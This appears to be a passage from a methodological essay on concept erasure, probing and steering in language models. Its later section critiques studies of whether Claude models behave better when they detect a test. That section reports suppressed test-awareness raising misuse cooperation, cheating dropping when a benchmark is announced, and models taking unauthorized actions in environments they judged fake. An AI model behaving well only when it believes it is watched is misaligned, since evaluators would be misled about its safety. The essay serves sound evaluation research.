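The low scores for removal depend on how validation probes respond to vectors unlike any in their training data. Every sentence's subject has a number, so the probes were never trained on vectors without one. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation and see it as a problem with the idea of removing a concept, but it is also a problem with the measurement. Suppose the probe gives "singular" a probability of 90% for every erased vector. Its output would then carry no information about the subject's number, yet completeness would be only 0.2. Even if the probe always gave the share of singular subjects in the test data, about 70%, completeness would be only 0.60.

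Training a new probe on the erased vectors is a better test of whether the information is still there. The two completeness scores also aren't quite comparable, because a switch only has to push the vector far enough past the probe's boundary, while a removal has to put it exactly on the boundary.

Selectivity has a different weakness because it covers only the properties someone chose to check. Here that was a single property, which 83% of the test sentences don't have. An edit could distort tense or word frequency without lowering the selectivity score.

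Even a good score for the right property can be misleading, as the ten words show. A validation probe for part of speech, trained on balanced words, would use only the label number. LEACE sets that number to zero, so the probe assigns noun and verb a probability of 50% each, and completeness is a perfect 1. If the probe for the ending assigns the right answer a probability of 88% before the edit, LEACE has a selectivity of 0.81 and a reliability of 0.89, higher than any method in the table. Yet erasing part of speech with LEACE changes 36% of the output variance of a model that doesn't use part of speech. A modest change to another feature is enough to cause a false positive if the model gives that feature a lot of weight.

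A probe and a model may also use different information. Tucker and colleagues tested this with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where the missing word is "were" if both were falling and "was" if only the dog was. They edited the model's vectors to fit one reading or the other. In a BERT model trained to predict words, the predictions shifted as expected when the edits were guided by a probe that predicts the distance between words in the sentence's grammatical tree. They did not when the edits were guided by a probe that predicts each word's depth in the tree, although that probe was also accurate.

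In a BERT model trained to answer questions, none of the edits had a consistent effect, even though the probes decoded the intended structure from the edited vectors. Those edits would have passed a check with a validation probe of the same kind. The model may not use sentence structure, or it may use a form of sentence structure that the probes don't detect.

### Restaurant reviews with known effects

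Changing the input avoids the need for validation probes. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unknown. This gave 15,089 texts in total. Five people labeled each text, and the majority label matched the goal of the rewrite in 99% of cases.

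The researchers then trained models to predict a review's star rating. The reference effect is the model's output for one version of a review minus its output for another. In BERT, changing the review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

Each explanation method had to estimate these effects without seeing the rewritten review. The table gives each method's errors for BERT, one for the direction of the change in the predicted probabilities and one for its size.

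| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Difference between average outputs | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Regression on all four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Output for a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The "similar review" method, a simple baseline, finds a real review with the aspects that the rewritten one should have and uses the model's output for that review instead. Neither this method nor the regression uses the model's internal representations, yet both estimated the size of the effects better than INLP and CausaLM did. INLP was among the best at estimating direction in BERT, but its size estimates were worse than random guesses. In GPT-2, its direction estimates were also no better than guessing.

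The regression did better than the simple difference between averages, as we'd expect if holding the other aspects fixed removes some omitted variable bias. It also adapts its estimate to each review, which may explain some of the improvement.

INLP may get the size of effects wrong partly because it can estimate only the effect of making an aspect unknown, whichever change the benchmark measures. CausaLM has the same limitation. In BERT, changing the food from negative to unknown raises the rating by 1.00 star, while changing it from negative to positive raises the rating by 1.90. A method that estimates the effect of removing an aspect will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of switching it between negative and positive.

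The reference effects aren't perfect. One pair of rewrites was supposed to differ only in whether the ambiance was negative or unknown, but the two texts were "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which people rated one star and five stars.

### Synthetic texts with known causes

*LIBERTy* replaces human rewriting with a process whose rules the researchers wrote themselves:

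1. A set of equations determines each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and some random noise.
2. GPT-4o writes a text from these values, along with a randomly chosen persona and a template for the structure. It runs at temperature zero, which removes random sampling of words.
3. To change a concept, the researchers keep the noise, persona and template, set the new value, and recalculate any concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again.
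4. The reference effect is the studied model's output for the new text minus its output for the old one.

In the job application dataset, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change those too. The reference effect includes these indirect effects, so a method that held education fixed would measure a different effect. The other two datasets cover nurses' risk of violence at work and patients' descriptions of their symptoms.

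The researchers applied LEACE only to concepts that can be absent, so they tested it on just the patients. A patient can have no headache, but gender and occupation have no equivalent state. Their reference effects are all changes from one value to another, so the benchmark has no text to compare with a representation from which either concept is missing.

Even for symptoms, erasure produces a point between the two classes instead of the absent state. If 30% of patients have a headache, oracle erasure moves those patients 70% of the way towards the average patient without one, and moves everyone else 30% of the way towards the average patient with one. With a linear readout, the measured effects are 70% and 30% of the effect of moving all the way. Two symptoms that affect the model's output equally can therefore get different scores just because one is more common.

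The table compares LEACE with a matching method on the three models where the researchers ran both. The matching method looks for similar texts that have the new value of the symptom and compares the model's outputs. Error distance combines errors in direction and size, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on the probability of a diagnosis. Guessing would score about 0.5.

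| Model | LEACE: error | Matching: error | LEACE: order | Matching: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

LEACE was on average slightly worse than guessing at ordering the effects for individual patients. It did better at ranking the seven symptoms by their overall importance to each model, with 13 of the 21 pairs in the right order on average, compared with 18 for matching. (Matching had an advantage on DeBERTa, because it measured similarity with another DeBERTa model trained on the same task.)

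Omitted variable bias probably contributed to the poor results for LEACE. The disease causes the symptoms in this dataset, so symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together. Erasing dizziness therefore also removes some information about sensitivity to light. Fitting the eraser on a balanced set of patients would be a good test of this explanation.

A method's ranking can also depend on who made the reference texts. *LIBERTy* notes that asking a language model to rewrite the text had given the best explanations on the restaurant reviews, but matching did better on its own datasets. It suggests that language models did well on the reviews because they edit text much as the human writers did. Its own reference texts depend on GPT-4o following instructions, and people who checked them found all the intended concept values in the patients' descriptions but only 85% in the job applications.

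### Planting the answer

Both benchmarks measure reliance on the input. By that standard, the ten-word model relies on part of speech, so a positive result from erasure is correct. To check a claim about an internal variable, we need to build some models that use the concept and others that ignore it. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers not to use a concept. We also need models that do use it, because a method that never gives a positive result would be right about every model that ignores the concept.

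A planted test could work like this:

1. **Match the data.** Use text in which the concept goes with other features about as strongly as it does in the real study.
2. **Build both kinds of model.** Train some models on a task whose answer depends on the concept even when the correlated feature is fixed. Train others on a task that depends only on the correlated feature, with balanced examples so that the concept can't help.
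3. **Check that the planting worked.** Change the concept in the input while keeping the correlated feature the same. The output should change in the first kind of model and stay the same in the second. Artificial sentences make this much easier.
4. **Run the full procedure on every model**, including the random-direction and restored-label comparisons. Decide beforehand what counts as a positive result.
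5. **Vary the conditions.** Repeat the test with new random starting weights and with several strengths of correlation, including zero.
6. **Report both error rates.** False positives are models that ignore the concept but get a positive result. Misses are models that use it but get a negative one.

We can try a small version of this check on three models from earlier sections, whose weights we know. The last two columns give the share of output variance that changes when we erase part of speech.

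| Model | Uses part of speech? | Ordinary LEACE | LEACE fitted on balanced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 2C | No | 36% (false positive) | 0% |
| S = 1.2Z + 1.6U | Yes | 36% | 36% |
| S = 0.6Z − C | Yes | 0% (miss) | 56% |

Ordinary LEACE gives the right answer only for the second model, while the balanced version gives the right answer for all three. A test with only the second model would have made the two methods look equally good.

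A real test needs many more models. If 20 models that don't use the concept all test negative, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% takes about 60 such models, all testing negative.

The two error rates also determine how strongly a positive result supports the claim that a model uses the concept. Suppose the procedure gives a positive result for 18 of 20 models that use the concept and for 8 of 20 that don't. A positive result is then 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely from a model that uses the concept as from one that doesn't. If the probability that a model uses the concept was 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to about 69%.

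These rates apply only to models similar to the planted ones. A small classifier trained for one task may store a concept quite differently from a large language model. Researchers can reduce this difference by fine-tuning copies of the model they want to study, some to use the concept and others to ignore it.

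## Judging two claims about current language models

The BERT experiments concerned grammar. Researchers now use similar edits to ask whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, and whether a model that describes itself as a risk-taker takes more risks. The same problems come up, so it helps to put the same questions to each claim, in this order:

1. Which sense of "relies on" does the claim need, and which one did the experiment test?
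2. What did the edit change?
3. Which correlated features could produce the same result?
4. How accurate are the labels and controls?
5. Did the researchers hold anything fixed that they should have left free?
6. Has anyone tried the method on a model where the answer is known?

### Claude's awareness of being tested

Developers test a model's behavior before they release it, and the model can often detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to measure this effect by suppressing Claude's internal representation of being tested and then running the tests.

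*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two ways Anthropic found the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some directions came from sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety". Others came from pairs of prompts, one introducing a scenario as fiction and the other as real. Steering against these directions made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, and sometimes made its responses worse. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on interpretability research, reports that the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to 8% after the representation was suppressed.

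The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was milder. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model. Other evaluations changed little. The claim to judge is Anthropic's conclusion that "to some extent" the model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggest.

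Anthropic continued this work in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on tests of those models. The report has a section on inhibiting the same kind of representation. It also says that steering Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Later in June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that evaluation awareness had so far shown only modest effects on behavior.

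Anthropic's conclusion is about what the model would do if the input changed so that the same request came from a real user. The experiment leaves the input alone and edits the representation, so it tests how the frozen later layers respond to a changed vector. That response can differ from how the model would respond to a changed input.

A more direct test changes the input. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belongs to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. For Fable 5.2, this is fairly direct evidence of input reliance, though peralice calls it tentative. The line also implies that someone will look at the model's conduct, which could have reduced cheating more than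 the word "benchmark" did. Testing a line about a benchmark that measures speed would help to separate the two effects.

Erasure removes the difference between a model's representations of tests and of real use. Suppression instead adds the same vector to every representation, which moves those of tests towards those of real use. It has the same fault as the edit that turned the noun "decision" into a verb and also changed its ending number.

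Safety tests contain far more harmful requests than ordinary use does, so moving the tests towards real use can also make each request look less harmful to the model. The model would then cooperate more with misuse even if it never used its representation of being tested.

Steering moves every vector by the same amount, so a new probe can still tell tests from real use after the edit. The usual check on erasure therefore doesn't apply, and researchers need other evidence that the model now treats a test as real use. That evidence is mixed for Opus 4.6. thezvi reports that steering reduced how often the model talked about being tested but, on at least some measures, did little to its unspoken awareness. If so, the measured effect may be an underestimate.

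The edit may also have changed a correlated feature, most obviously how harmful the request seems. Suppression mainly increased cooperation with misuse. We'd expect that if the edit made requests look less harmful, but also if the model refuses because it thinks someone is testing it, so the pattern doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

Another possibility, which Anthropic itself raises, is that Claude recognizes misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, and does so with real misusers too. If so, the model uses the representation, but the tests don't overstate how well it behaves. thezvi replies that this hypothesis shouldn't be so difficult to test.

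How artificial the scenario seems is harder to classify. A model presumably infers that it's being tested partly from an implausible plot, so some of this feature belongs to the concept. But an artificial scenario could also make the model behave worse, because nobody gets hurt in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts examined with a tool that translates internal activations into sentences. In some, the model represented the situation as an evaluation, never said so and behaved well. In others, it represented the environment as fake and took an action it had no authorization for. Suppression might worsen behavior in the first group and improve it in the second, so the average change could be modest because two larger effects partly cancel.

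Comparing against random directions can't show whether the result is specific to test awareness, because random directions carry almost no information about harm. A more useful comparison is a direction for harmfulness, fitted on ordinary conversations and scaled to disrupt unrelated text as much as the test-awareness direction does. If steering against it produces the same pattern of behavior, the original result isn't specific.

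"Fiction", "AI safety", "being tested" and "being graded" are different concepts. A novelist's request for help with a murder scene involves fiction but is real use, and a good test may contain nothing that looks fictional. Errors from labeling one concept as another depend on the content of the request, so they could create an apparent effect as well as hide a real one.

More recent figures have a different problem, which is that they don't come from an intervention on the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that awareness shaped a concrete choice. But a judge model assigns the scores after an investigator has read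 the model's activations, and nobody changes anything to see whether the choice would have been different, so the method is closer to probing than to amnesic probing. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

**What to hold fixed.** The requests should be equally harmful in tests and real use. But holding the model's internal estimate of that harm fixed could block part of the effect of awareness, because awareness of a test may change the estimate. The analysis also shouldn't be limited to transcripts in which the model doesn't mention being tested, because mentioning it is a consequence of awareness.

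*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* provides half of a known-answer test. The researchers trained a model to behave differently in evaluations. They started with documents stating that it uses Python type hints (optional notes about what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations but not when deployed. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation.

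So the method can detect reliance that researchers planted. But this is an easy case, because type hints have nothing to do with harm, and it can't reveal false positives. Testing for those would require training a model to refuse harmful requests equally often in tests and in real use, then checking that suppressing test awareness doesn't change how often it refuses. One model's result also may not carry over to another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness had different effects in different open models. In Qwen3, steering towards unawareness doubled how often the model carried out harmful tasks.

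On this evidence, the edit probably makes some Claude models more willing to help with misuse. It is much less clear that the models had been refusing because they recognized a test.

The experiment that would most change this verdict pairs real misuse attempts with tests that contain equally harmful requests. Researchers would fit the direction on these pairs, then set each test's value along it to match the paired real attempt, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. If the real attempts' values are already as high as the tests' values, the edit will change almost nothing and the original test results can stand. If they are lower, and the model cooperates with misuse more often after the edit, the tests do overstate how careful the model is.

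### Risk-taking, in words and in choices

Asking a model how it will act would be a convenient way for developers to predict its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same internal directions affect both what a model says about its appetite for risk and how much risk it takes. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3.

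Two tasks from psychology measured the model's behavior. In the Columbia Card Task, the model receives a description of 32 face-down cards and outputs how many it would turn over. Each gain card adds points, and a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. The score is the log-odds of choosing more than 16 cards. In the other task, the model outputs how many times it would pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point.

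For self-report, the researchers used two questionnaires. In DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things. The BFI-44 has 44 statements about personality, none about risk, so the researchers scored it by how closely the answers match the typical profile of human risk-takers.

They then built steering vectors from four sources:

- **Task instructions**, such as "Flip as many cards as possible".
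- **The model's own choices**, by comparing situations in which it would turn over many cards with those in which it would turn over few.
- **Risk descriptions** of a person who, for example, seeks thrills.
- **Personality profiles** that never mention risk.

They added each vector to the middle layers, then subtracted it, and recorded the difference in the output. The table gives the median difference, measured in standard deviations of the results for random directions. They counted a difference of more than 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction as an effect.

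| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the BFI-44 |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves but not what they did. Vectors built from the models' own choices did the reverse. Stronger steering didn't change this, and the methods ranked similarly when the same texts were put in the prompt.

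Only the task instructions affected both outputs. To find out why, Kocielnik and colleagues removed other directions from the steering vectors before adding them, a step they call orthogonalization. These included "shortcut" directions for features such as task wording, large quantities and answer format.

| Removed from the vector | Effect measured | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that affect the other output | Task instructions on behavior | 97% |
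| | Own choices on behavior | 92% |
| | Task instructions on self-report | 102% |
| Twelve shortcut directions | Task instructions on behavior | 32% |
| | Own choices on behavior | 74% |
| | Each of the three sources that affect self-report | 64–66% |

They also used a fuller erasure, which deletes directions from the model's own vectors at every layer and every token. When they erased the directions of other sources that affect the same output, 61% of the behavioral effect remained for task instructions and 40% for own choices. Of the effect on self-report, 38% remained for risk descriptions and 32% for personality profiles.

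Finally, Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a vector that affects behavior with one that affects self-report. When both vectors pointed towards risk or both pointed away from it, behavior and self-report shifted in the same direction 91% of the time. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two shifted in opposite directions 77% of the time. They conclude that separate directions affect behavior and self-report, that the task instructions affected behavior mostly through wording cues, and that self-report is "at best a weak tamper-prone signal of behavior".

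The conclusion that a shared disposition is missing is about an internal variable. Adding a vector tests whether a frozen model responds to a push in some direction, and a model may respond strongly even when its own vectors hardly vary along that direction in ordinary use. The percentages from the removals likewise measure changes in the effect of the push, which may not reflect what normally determines the model's output.

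The study's claim that pushing one output need not move the other is better supported. General damage can't explain that result, because each kind of vector affected one output and barely changed the other. The mixing experiment adds less evidence than it seems to. In a linear model, the effects of two added vectors add up, so its result would follow from the first table. The count also doesn't reflect how large the changes were.

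Little was lost when the researchers removed the directions that affect the other output, because the vectors were already nearly at right angles. But this is the default in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the absolute cosine between two random directions averages about 0.012. Directions at right angles can also carry related information. In the ten-word example, the label number and the ending number lie along perpendicular axes but have a correlation of 0.6.

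The comparison of cosines gives better evidence of separation. Pairs of vectors that affect the same output had a cosine similarity 0.41 higher, on average, than pairs that affect different outputs. Some of that similarity may come from where the researchers read the vectors, since they read the task vectors at the point where the model makes its choice and most of the personality vectors from neutral text. They argue that this difference alone doesn't produce the main result, because the prompts, which have no reading point, gave the same ordering.

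The fuller erasure is harder to interpret. In an extra test, deleting the twelve shortcut directions from the model's own vectors eliminated the steering effect on self-report, while deleting twelve random directions left 99% of it. But deleting the shortcut directions also changed the model's answers when there was no steering, so Kocielnik and colleagues caution that it may have disrupted how the model produces answers in general.

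**Correlated features.** The own-choice vectors have the largest effect on behavior, but they are also the most suspect, because the researchers built them by sorting situations by the model's expected answer. The label is therefore a version of the answer, as it was in the BERT experiment, and the vector may represent "a large number goes here".

The vector may also represent the odds of drawing a loss card. The card situations differ in how many loss cards there are and how much is at stake, and a sensible player turns over more cards when few of them are loss cards. Adding the vector could therefore make the odds seem better to the model without making it more willing to take risks. Only 7% of the effect carried over to the other task, which fits either explanation better than it fits a general taste for risk. If the vector doesn't represent risk-taking, its independence from self-report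 is little evidence of whether self-report and risk-taking share a disposition.

Sixteen of the statements in the BFI-44 questionnaire are reverse-scored, so a tendency to give high ratings largely cancels out. DOSPERT has no reverse-scored items, so a vector that makes the model prefer large numbers would raise the DOSPERT score. This could partly explain why task instructions had a much larger effect on DOSPERT than on the BFI-44. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the difference to DOSPERT's questions being about risk.

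The standard deviation used as the unit is also imprecise, because it was estimated from only eight random directions per model. With eight independent draws, the true value could be anywhere from two-thirds to twice the estimate. The effect of 42 is large enough that this uncertainty doesn't matter, but the effect of 6.2 is less secure.

Removing the quantity directions accounts for most of the drop to 32%, and it's the most doubtful step in the study. In both tasks, taking more risk means naming a larger number, so quantity may be a mediator, in which case removing it would block a real effect. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may be part of the intended strategy, but still describe the effect as mostly a shortcut. About 32% of the effect is genuine if quantity is only a shortcut, but all of it could be genuine if quantity is a mediator.

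This also weakens their argument about what the controls miss. They say that any shortcut they overlooked would inflate the remaining effect, so the separation between words and behavior is, if anything, understated. That is right for features that merely accompany the instruction, but removing a mediator makes the separation look larger than it is. They also caution that they studied one trait in mid-sized models, and that each behavioral result comes from a single decision rather than a sequence of actions.

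The mixing experiment shows that researchers can make the two outputs agree or disagree, but it doesn't show that the method would find a shared disposition if there were one. Kocielnik and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on risky choices led models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Such models would make a good test with a known answer, once researchers had confirmed, by changing the input, that one trained disposition affects both outputs. The method should then find a vector that changes both outputs, and still does so after the shortcut is removed. If it doesn't, its failure to find such a vector in ordinary models is little evidence that they lack a shared disposition.

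The study gives good evidence that making these four models describe themselves as risk-takers doesn't make them take more risks in these two tasks. It gives weaker evidence that no shared disposition exists, because removing the quantity cues may also have removed part of the risk-taking.

The most useful further experiment would reverse the scale by asking the model how many of the 32 cards it would leave face down. A vector for risk should now lower the number, while a vector for large quantities should raise it. If the original task-instruction vector lowers the number and still makes the model describe itself as a risk-taker, it carries more than a preference for large numbers, and the case for a shared disposition becomes much stronger.
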